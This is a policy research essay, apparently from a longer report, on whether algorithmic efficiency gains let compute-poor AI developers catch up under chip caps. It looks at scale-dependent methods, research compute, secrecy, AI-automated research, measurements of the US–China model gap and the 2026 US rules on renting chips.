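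*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers the case of fixed compute. The inventions that made algorithms 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025 give only a 155-fold gain when compute is held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency then doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7. For a stock ratio of 20, this would lengthen the latecomer's delay from about 2.5 years to 4.7. Most of the 155-fold gain still comes from the Transformer, so the delay would be longer without another invention of that size.

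*Rethinking LLM Advancement* divides innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even hurt in small models. From published results, the researchers estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50, sparse attention (in which each token looks at only some of the earlier ones) by 4.8 to 7, and mixture of experts by about 7. In their tests on small models, three compute-independent techniques together cut compute by a factor of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent techniques made the smaller model worse and performed about as well as the baseline in the larger one.

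These tests are consistent with the classification, but the evidence for the large gains comes from other people's experiments. Henry Josephson, a member of the team, reports that their model had only about 165 million parameters. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) nonetheless estimates that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain in efficiency.

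Mixture of experts, the source of DeepSeek's largest saving in V3, probably gives larger gains at larger scale. The MIT group counted it as a fixed 2-fold gain, but Forethought cites two other studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Reinforcement learning of the kind that produced R1 may also need scale, since a model has to solve some problems by itself before training can reward it. Nobody has measured how that gain varies with compute.

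How much a latecomer loses depends on how few chips it has. At the pace of V3's pre-training, a company with the equivalent of 250,000 H100s could perform about 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two months, and Google, with 20 times as many chips, about 9 × 10²⁷. Mixture of experts and the 2022 rule for dividing compute already help in training runs well below the smaller figure, so a latecomer of this size gets most of their benefit, though a university with eight GPUs gets little. The latecomer would miss out entirely only on methods that start to work at a scale between its own largest run and Google's, and nobody knows whether such methods exist.

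Some gains may even favour small developers. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* suggests that careful filtering of training text probably helps small models most. Filtering too hard leaves so little text that a large model has to train on the same text dozens of times, which gives worse results. Forethought cites a paper, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

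The researchers who ran those small-model tests also argue that compute savings are the wrong way to value better model designs, because many of those designs mainly made larger runs possible. Without them, large runs become unstable or exceed the chips' memory. A latecomer needs this kind of progress less because its runs are smaller, and it can adopt the designs later.

### Chips needed to find better methods

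A latecomer can adopt a published method without having the chips to invent it, but it needs chips for experiments if it wants to find its own. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, has the most systematic public data on how many. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. For each one, he used the paper that introduced it to estimate how much compute the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. The table converts his hardware figures into H100s, at 1,000 trillion FLOP/s each.

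| Innovation | Total FLOP in the experiments | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens (2016) | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling a model's numbers (2019) | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 |
| ZeRO, a way of spreading a model over many GPUs (2020) | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention (2022) | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |

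At full speed, eight H100s could repeat all the experiments in the original Transformer paper in under an hour and a half. A quarter of the 36 innovations used almost no FLOP, because they do the same mathematics faster. Researchers can check such a method in a few training steps, but they may need many chips to do it, as with ZeRO.

Barnett then estimated that about half of the 36 would have been possible if nobody could use more than eight H100s. A limit equal to the compute that trained GPT-2 gives about the same result. He concludes that caps alone would not slow progress dramatically. He expects the same of US export controls, because rival states probably have enough hardware already.

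This count takes each innovation separately. Many laboratories pursuing different ideas made these discoveries, so the count doesn't show that a single laboratory with eight H100s would have found half of them. Barnett notes that his data leave out most failed experiments and the later work of checking that a method still helps in large models, which can take far more compute than the original paper. His catalogue also omits post-training and everything that closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic developed for themselves. However, researchers with few chips would probably run smaller experiments and stop bad ones sooner.

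Compute needs have also grown. Excluding innovations that used almost no FLOP, the compute used to develop a new method grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips alone don't explain the growth. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP, more than a quarter of V3's final training run, and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A company with 250,000 H100s would have far more than that, and on the same trend the median innovation would not need its whole stock until about 2035. Part of the growth probably reflects researchers using whatever hardware they had, and a freeze on chip holdings would remove that part.

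Small experiments do not always predict results in large models. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI's newsletter. Scale-dependent methods look unimpressive in small tests even though they help large models. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while running, attracted little notice in 2019 because researchers tried it on models too small to run short of memory.

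Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and economic growth, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He notes that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer developers now train frontier models. Josephson replies that the meaning of "small" has shifted. A test on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small beside a frontier run but much larger than most independent researchers can afford, and he thinks tests of that size can identify most of the promising ideas. If so, only latecomers with a few hundred chips or fewer would lose access to discovery. DeepSeek's trials of 8-bit training show that a developer with a few thousand chips can do such work but finds it a burden.

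An incumbent can still run 20 times as many tests, or run them closer to full scale. Forethought adds that scale-dependent methods are easier to recognise in larger tests. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, a carefully tuned LSTM might come close to a badly tuned Transformer, but at 10²³ FLOP even a poor Transformer would win easily. Small savings are easy to confuse with good tuning. Researchers long thought that SGD, an old rule for adjusting parameters, was hopeless for Transformers, until others found that it needed small batches of data and the right settings. The MIT group then measured the remaining gap at less than 2-fold.

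No public source shows how many chips the leading companies devote to experiments of each size. But they spend most of their compute budget on research and development, which suggests that they, at least, don't consider a few H100s enough.

### Secrecy

Barnett's catalogue includes 17 innovations in DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek developed five of them, and the other twelve came from outside, some from richer companies such as Google and Meta. Developers tend to cite their own work, so this count probably overstates DeepSeek's share.

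Leading companies no longer publish most of what they find. Josephson quotes Amodei as writing that every frontier company regularly discovers ways to get more from its compute, many of them small (about 1.2-fold), some medium-sized (about 2-fold) and occasionally one very large (about 10-fold). Outsiders can't check this, but it fits Liang's estimate that the best Chinese developers needed four times the compute of the best foreign ones. The public recipes and text collections in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* improved by 1.57-fold a year, while estimates from released models, including closed ones, start at about 3-fold. Secret methods could explain part of the difference, as could the limits of the paper's small tests.

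Incumbents could use what DeepSeek published about V3. If latecomers publish their methods and incumbents don't, the incumbents' lead in effective compute grows even when chip stocks are frozen. Suppose an incumbent's methods become three times as efficient each year, and a factor of 2 comes from discoveries it keeps secret. The latecomer's methods then improve only 1.5-fold a year. If the incumbent has 20 times the latecomer's chip stock, the latecomer would need 7.4 years to reach the incumbent's starting level of effective compute, compared with 2.7 years if the incumbent shared every gain. The ratio of the incumbent's effective compute to the latecomer's would double each year, reaching 640 after five years.

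Secrets usually leak, however. Employees change jobs, other researchers have the same idea, and a released model reveals something about how its developer trained it. If latecomers learn each secret a year late, they are always one year of secret gains behind. The ratio of effective compute is then 40 instead of 20, and the delay is 3.4 years. Liang's factor of four, combined with a 20-fold difference in chips, would make the delay about four years.

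Distillation also lets a latecomer learn from a stronger model without knowing the developer's secret training methods. Epoch AI's newsletter cites an early example, DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the capability of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, with about 3% of the training compute. Incumbents can limit this by restricting access to their best models or not releasing them.

Secrecy is valuable to a latecomer because only an improvement that the incumbent lacks reduces the ratio of the incumbent's effective compute to its own. DeepSeek gave up that advantage by publishing, though in return outside engineers adopt and improve its open software. To close the gap through methods alone, a latecomer has to find better methods than the incumbent's and keep them secret for some time, while doing its research on fewer chips.

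### AI systems that do research

Companies increasingly use AI systems to write code, run experiments and analyse results. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI (September 2026), in *Research acceleration*, announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. Both companies assessed their own work. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and published only totals, so outsiders can't tell which tasks Claude leads.

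If AI systems do the research, more chips mean more researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this directly. Research consists of many tasks that all have to be done, and AI can do only a share α of them. With L human researchers and AI labour X, measured in the number of people it is equivalent to, research output is

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

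X is the number of chips that run AI researchers, multiplied by how much work each chip does. The constant σ describes how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which means not very well. The formula holds as long as α is at most X/(L + X). Above that, people and AI share the automated tasks, and output is L + X.

The table compares a hypothetical incumbent and latecomer with equally large staffs. The latecomer's chips supply AI labour equal to the labour of its staff, and the incumbent's supply 20 times as much. Research output is given as a multiple of what the staff would produce without AI.

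| Share of research tasks AI can do | Latecomer | Incumbent | Incumbent's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.2× |
| 50% | 2.0 | 4.8 | 2.4× |
| 90% | 2.0 | 20.1 | 10× |

At 25%, the tasks that only people can do limit both developers, so 20 times the chips produce only about 20% more research. At 90%, the incumbent does ten times as much research as the latecomer. Anthropic's 26% is close to the 25% row, although leading work under human supervision isn't the same as doing it alone.

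The incumbent would probably also have better models, and could therefore automate a larger share of its research. Tadepalli estimates that each time the length of task AI can complete doubles, about 60% of the remaining human-only work becomes automatable. If the incumbent's models handle tasks 4.3 times as long, as estimated earlier for a stock ratio of 20, it can automate about 93% of its research when the latecomer can automate half. The incumbent's research output is then about 10 times the latecomer's, instead of 2.4 times. This calculation combines several uncertain estimates, so the direction of the change is fairly reliable but its size is not.

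Ideas become harder to find, so each further improvement in methods takes more research. Tadepalli's central estimate is that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, measured by the research output of each chip. At that rate, an incumbent that consistently did ten times as much research as a latecomer and kept the results secret would eventually have methods about 12 times as efficient. If it did 1.2 times as much research, its methods would be about 1.2 times as efficient.

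The larger fear is that better methods will supply more AI labour, which will find still better methods. Tadepalli calls this a software intelligence explosion if progress keeps accelerating while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed, as it would under a freeze on stocks. In the model, this happens only if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles efficiency and AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Otherwise, progress eventually slows. If both conditions hold, an incumbent that starts ahead and shares nothing pulls further ahead until something outside the model stops it.

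Tadepalli estimates the efficiency condition at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), where anything above 1 is enough, and the automation condition at 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that drew their inputs from the published ranges, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency gains alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest gains produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

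But the model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments and training, which would be scarce under a cap. If experiments can't proceed without more compute, adding AI researchers mostly produces more untested ideas. Estimates of how far researchers can make up for missing compute range from not at all to quite easily. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, past efficiency gains came partly from larger training runs that made scale-dependent methods useful, so earlier work overstates how much of the progress came from researchers. Its author now thinks a self-sustaining explosion in software progress is less likely because of limits on compute, but still sees about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of progress in one year.

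Data could be another limit. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of training data would slow such a feedback loop but not stop it. Ryan Greenblatt, whom *Pretraining progress is mostly data* cites, has pointed out that many past improvements in data are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial. They would filter a collection of text in many ways, train a model on each version and keep the best. Each trial takes chips, so an incumbent could run many more than a latecomer.

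## How Chinese developers have fared under export controls

By the calculations so far, a latecomer is unlikely to catch up through efficiency gains alone. China is the closest real case for testing those calculations. The US has limited Chinese developers' chip purchases since October 2022, and several institutions have measured how far behind these developers are.

### How the controls differ from a treaty cap

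The US controls restrict only what China and some other countries can buy, whereas a treaty would bind incumbents and latecomers alike. American companies can add as many chips as they can afford, so a latecomer whose stock doesn't grow falls further behind every year. If the controls worked perfectly, they would be harsher on a latecomer than a freeze that applied to everyone.

Export controls have worked only partly. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, and other chips reached China illegally. The controls also don't cover chips made in China, which would count toward a treaty cap. A narrow gap between Chinese developers and the leaders could therefore mean that better methods make up for missing chips, or that Chinese developers had more computing power than the controls were meant to allow.

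### The measured gap

Epoch AI has the longest series on the gap between Chinese and US models. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese score on its Epoch Capabilities Index and counts how long ago the leading US model last scored the same or lower. The gap therefore grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer beats the previous best Chinese score. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. A later Epoch AI comparison sets open-weight models against closed ones. This is nearly the same comparison, because almost all leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American ones do not.

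The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing centre, uses the same kind of S-shaped curve as the *Rosetta Stone* paper, but for single tasks instead of whole tests. In CAISI (2026), its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and

probability of solving the task = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is the curve, which runs from 0 to 1. CAISI fitted this formula to 35 models and 16 tests, then drew trend lines through the best models from each country. It tested V4-Pro on nine of its tests, which it had chosen before seeing any results. Two were tests that DeepSeek could not have trained on.

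The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), with earlier closed models on hacking skills only.

Others report the gap as a percentage of a score. Business Today (2026) gives the figure from Stanford University's AI Index. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) and The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) report updates from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm. The October update uses LiveBench, a public ranking based on questions and puzzles. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives the most recent scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and a newer estimate from Epoch AI.

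| Who measured | When | What they compared | How far China was behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and US models | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | V4-Pro and the US trend | 8 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 on hacking, against closed models | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 in most of 2025) |
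| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | Autumn 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Stanford, in Business Today | March 2026 | Best Chinese and US models | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | June 2026 | Best Chinese and US models | 6% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Business Times | October 2026 | Best scores on LiveBench | 3% |
| Artificial Analysis, in Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Best Chinese and US models | 18 points out of 65, or 28% |

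### Why the estimates differ

The percentages from Bloomberg Intelligence and Artificial Analysis are based on tests with a maximum score, where gaps shrink as models approach it. In October, DeepSeek's best LiveBench score was 81.1 out of 100 and Anthropic's was 83.4, so DeepSeek missed 14% more points (18.9 against 16.6). Only three of the top 15 models in that ranking were Chinese. Stanford's 2.7% compares LM Arena ratings, which have no maximum, but the percentage depends on an arbitrary starting point. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the percentage without changing how often either model wins.

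The choice of tests matters even more. CAISI's results for V4-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest US model in the comparison, show why:

| Test | V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language, not public) | 44% | 78% |
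| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 71% |

Across all nine tests, CAISI's formula gives GPT-5.5 about 12 times V4-Pro's odds of solving a given task, a much larger gap than in the first two rows, where China seems to have almost caught up. CAISI calculated that the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report would put V4-Pro only about two months behind. DeepSeek may have picked tests that suited its model, or its training may have prepared the model better for well-known tests than for unfamiliar ones. CAISI is part of a government that wants to show that its controls work, but it reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score to rule out errors in its set-up.

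*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three ways to convert a gap in scores into months. The lag is short if counted from the release of the first leading model that beats the follower, and long if counted from the last one that the follower beats. The third way, which scaling01 prefers and CAISI uses, is to compare smooth trend lines. Epoch AI's US–China series uses the shortest count. The choice can matter a lot. For example, the four-month gap between open and closed models corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's index, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year.

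Models can also be close to the frontier in one skill and far behind in another. Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models in a ranking of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). The same month, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly behind the newest frontier models at hacking.

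Artificial Analysis's figures are hard to compare over time because it keeps changing its tests. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives mid-2026 scores of 51 for GLM-5.2 and 56 for the best US model listed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives GLM-5.3 a score of 60 in August. By late November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The top Chinese score fell because Artificial Analysis had added tests on which Chinese models did poorly, not because the models had become worse. Anthropic had also released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65.

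The estimates in months are more useful than the percentages, and CAISI's is probably the most reliable because it uses some private tests and compares trends. Most of the evidence puts China four to eight months behind through the autumn of 2026, with some signs that the gap is narrowing and none that it is steadily widening. This conflicts with a model in which everyone gets the same efficiency gains and only the Americans add chips, since that model predicts a growing gap.

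### What the gap implies about compute

If effective compute at the frontier grows about tenfold a year, a seven-month lag means a 3.8-fold difference in effective compute (10^(7/12)). A four-month lag means a 2.2-fold difference, and an eight-month lag a 4.6-fold difference. The difference in chips is much larger, since five American companies own about 14 times as much AI computing power as all Chinese companies together.

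Chinese developers are closer to the frontier than one would expect from their share of chips. The comparison is rough, because neither country puts all its chips into one model, and American companies also use theirs to serve far more customers.

Better methods explain part of this. CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4-Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. Epoch AI estimates, with great uncertainty, that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while pre-training V4-Pro took about 10²⁵. By these figures, DeepSeek matched GPT-5 with roughly a sixth of the compute. That is equivalent to the compute required falling about 17-fold a year, which is within the range of published catch-up rates. This is an example of the access effect, but the comparison does not separate DeepSeek's own improvements from what it learned from others.

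According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 but much more post-training. Zhipu could therefore improve its model without another large pre-training run, though post-training also takes compute.

### Where China's computing power comes from

Chinese developers have used more computing power than ownership figures show. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that rented access to data centres outside China supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and that smuggled chips supply another fifth, according to Mint. The rest comes from legal imports and chips made in China.

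Without the rented and smuggled chips, Chinese developers would have had a little over half as much computing power. If their training runs had shrunk in proportion, their lag behind a frontier advancing tenfold a year would have grown from seven months to about ten. On these figures, rentals and smuggling only partly explain why the gap stayed narrow.

Other estimates differ widely, because smugglers don't report their sales and cloud companies rarely say who rents their chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and attributes most of it to Chinese-made chips and rented capacity. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the total.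 Nearly 300,000 of these come from court documents and press investigations, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. For 2024 alone, CNAS (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, gives a central estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Renting may have mattered even more than the Institute for Progress suggests. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's computing power by over 60%. In that case, rented chips would make up at least three-eighths of the total.

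The US deliberately let renting chips through the cloud stay legal for so long. Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that the Commerce Department could have attached conditions on remote access to its export licences, but had not used that power. Leaving the cloud open let US officials see what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud providers and gave Washington something to restrict later.

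Counting Chinese chips overstates the computing power they add. In testimony in June 2026, David Feith cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips that year, about 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million from the United States. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) identifies the main obstacles as the machines that print circuits onto chips and the production of fast memory. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun making a type of memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, according to Mint, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

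China's largest companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, are also believed to hold large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips. These work like grandfathered stocks, as DeepSeek's H800s did after October 2023.

Money matters as well as chips. The bank UBS estimated that capital spending by China's leading internet companies was about $57 billion in 2025, roughly a tenth of what their US counterparts spent, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried in January 2026. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April that Chinese developers concentrate on efficiency because they lack large-scale compute and capital. Part of the gap might therefore have existed without controls. A treaty that set a common ceiling on chip holdings would not solve this problem, because a latecomer would still have to afford its allowance.

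### Distillation

Chinese developers may also have gained from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A developer that does this doesn't have to work out how its rival trained the stronger model or run the experiments behind it.

American companies accuse Chinese developers of copying their models on a large scale, which the models' terms forbid. Several leading Chinese developers deny that copying explains their progress, Tom's Hardware reports. The American companies have made copying harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and developers increasingly hide the reasoning their models write before answering, which leaves outsiders less to learn from.

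No public study measures how much of China's progress came from distillation. Ho and colleagues found that distilled models barely affect the catch-up rate, but their finding covers only the cases that developers disclose. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than at other tasks. A model trained on another's answers learns mostly the skills those answers display. But Kimi K3 would show the same pattern if its developer had put less effort into training it to hack.

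Every leading model on Epoch AI's index from 2023 to 2025 was American. That would fit with Chinese developers relying on distillation, which cannot advance the frontier by itself, but a shortage of chips would also keep Chinese models from taking the lead.

If distillation did contribute much, the Chinese record is weaker evidence for argument A than it looks, because latecomers would have kept up partly by buying access to incumbents' best models. Under a treaty, incumbents could stop selling that access, and the gap would widen even though nobody's chip stock had changed.

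### What Chinese developers said before the new rules

Chinese researchers were less confident in January 2026 than the index figures might suggest. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, said at a conference in Beijing, "The truth may be that the gap is actually widening." He had reason to sound optimistic, because his company had gone public in Hong Kong days earlier.

At the same event, Justin Lin, who led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of any Chinese company leapfrogging OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less. The estimate was off the cuff, and his explanation was more informative. He said American companies dedicate huge amounts of compute to next-generation research, while serving existing customers uses up most of Alibaba's. A small stock of chips creates this disadvantage in research, and more efficient training alone would not remove it.

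By June, the mood had changed. Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model available, in early 2027. Tang replied that it "won't take that long".

Tang's two statements can be consistent, since he could expect to match a particular American model soon and still think that the Americans would be further ahead by then. Matching Fable would be an access effect, while argument A concerns the distance to the newest model. Researchers outside China have made the same distinction. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, told The Cipher Brief that efficiency and computing power "aren't substitutes at the frontier", where a developer needs both.

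### The rules of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the United States restricted the renting of chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the aim was to stop companies from getting round existing controls through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

The US Commerce Department's export rule measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's rated speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. Linked data centres count as one. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the threshold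 equals about 750 H100s.

The threshold of 750 chips is a little over a third of the cluster DeepSeek used for V3. With 750 chips, V3's training run would have taken about five months instead of under two. V4-Pro's pre-training used roughly three times as much compute and would have taken over a year. The threshold allows research and ordinary business use but not the training of a competitive flagship model.

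Several provisions extend its reach:

- It covers data centres that train or supply models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).
- It can cover chips that are already installed abroad, if their owner starts renting them to restricted customers, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.
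- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

The bureau will consider applications for rental licences case by case, and companies that already rent out more than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

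Companies began to report effects almost immediately. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be delayed. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expected the company's shortage of computing power to worsen over the next two years. Alibaba will increasingly train Qwen on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. Executives have legal and commercial reasons not to exaggerate such problems to investors, so these statements are stronger evidence than conference remarks. Zhipu has also postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware, but the only evidence for this is press reports.

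Tom's Hardware expects the Chinese lag to grow from between three and six months to as much as nine if barriers to distillation hold developers back further. *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, in The Straits Times, quotes Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, who told AFP that the chip rules and the barriers to distillation together amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term. Large companies can draw on their stockpiles and other income, but DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu have less to fall back on because they lose money and need new models to attract investors.

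Others expect the effect to fade. UBS thinks Chinese chip makers could supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. That share could rise simply because fewer foreign chips arrive, so a higher share doesn't necessarily mean China will have enough chips. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) points to the dozens of strong Chinese developers, any of which might produce the next breakthrough even if some current leaders stall.

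### What would test the levelling claim

The new rules are a better test of argument A than the previous four years were, because they should slow the growth of Chinese computing power while American companies keep expanding theirs. The table shows what to expect after a year if everyone's methods improve equally. It assumes that China starts seven months behind, American training compute grows 3.3-fold and methods become three times as efficient.

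| Change in Chinese developers' training compute over the year | Gap a year later |
|---|---|
| Halves | 17 months |
| Stays the same | 13 months |
| Doubles | 10 months |
| Grows 3.3-fold, like American compute | 7 months |

The nine-month forecast therefore implies that Chinese training compute will still more than double. If that compute stayed flat and the gap were a year or more, the levelling claim would be weaker, because efficiency gains would seem to help both sides about equally and the gap would seem to depend on chips. A treaty that froze chip stocks would then stop the ratio from growing but would not reduce it.

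The claim would gain support if the gap stayed at seven months or shrank while Chinese compute did not grow. For that to happen, Chinese developers' methods would have to improve about 3.3 times as much in the year as American ones. If latecomers could do this against a rival whose compute is still growing, they could presumably close the gap with one whose chip stock was frozen by treaty.

The gap between American and Chinese models has to be measured in ways that do not level off, such as the length of task a model can complete, or at least with hard tests that developers haven't seen. Another fall in the percentage gap on LiveBench would be weak evidence that Chinese developers are catching up. American companies might also hold back their strongest models, which would narrow the gap between released models without any improvement in Chinese ones.

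The new barriers to distillation arrived within weeks of the chip rules, so a widening gap could be due to either. Comparing Chinese companies would help separate the two causes. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have chip stockpiles but face the same barriers to distillation as everyone else. If they fell behind as fast as the smaller developers, the loss of distillation would be the more likely cause. If only the smaller developers fell behind, the cause would more likely be a lack of chips or money.

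Models released before the licence deadline in February 2027, and probably for some months after it, will have received much of their training on chips rented under the old rules. The first informative results are therefore likely to come in the second half of 2027.

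## Whether a limit on chips still limits capability

The new US rules may help settle argument A, which is about the gap between incumbents and latecomers. Argument B is about what capability anyone can reach under a cap, and most of its premises have held up so far. The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* found that only very tight caps would dramatically slow the research behind that fall. But B also assumes that chips stop mattering once an actor can train a model, and that premise is much weaker.

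### How long a cap delays a capability

Suppose a treaty freezes one holder at a million H100-class chips and another at 50,000. Each chip is rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and a training run gets 35% of that, slightly less than DeepSeek got from its H800s. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the smaller stock can perform

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

and the larger one 2.7 × 10²⁷. Now suppose that some dangerous capability takes 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, roughly 75 times what GPT-5 probably took to train. The large holder falls short by a factor of 1.8 and the small one by a factor of 37. If shared efficiency gains cut the requirement by a factor g each year, a holder has to wait

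years = ln(compute needed today / compute available) / ln g

before a 90-day run is enough. The table also includes someone with eight chips.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | 1,000,000 chips | 50,000 chips | 8 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× (public methods and data only) | 1.3 years | 8.0 years | 27 years |
| 3× | 0.6 years | 3.3 years | 11 years |
| 10× | 0.3 years | 1.6 years | 5.4 years |
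| 60× (the highest published estimate) | 0.1 years | 0.9 years | 3.0 years |

In every row, all three holders eventually reach the capability, so the cap only delays it. The length of the delay depends on the rate of algorithmic efficiency gains, which nobody knows well. For the holder of 50,000 chips, the delay is plausibly between less than a year and eight years.

The rate may also change. The small holder is probably faster at catching up with something that already exists than the large one is at moving the frontier. If the requirement falls threefold a year until the large holder succeeds and tenfold a year afterwards, the small holder needs 1.9 years instead of 3.3. But a freeze could slow research. If efficiency rose by a constant amount each year instead of a constant factor, starting at a pace equivalent to threefold a year, the small holder would wait more than 30 years and the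 large one about nine months.

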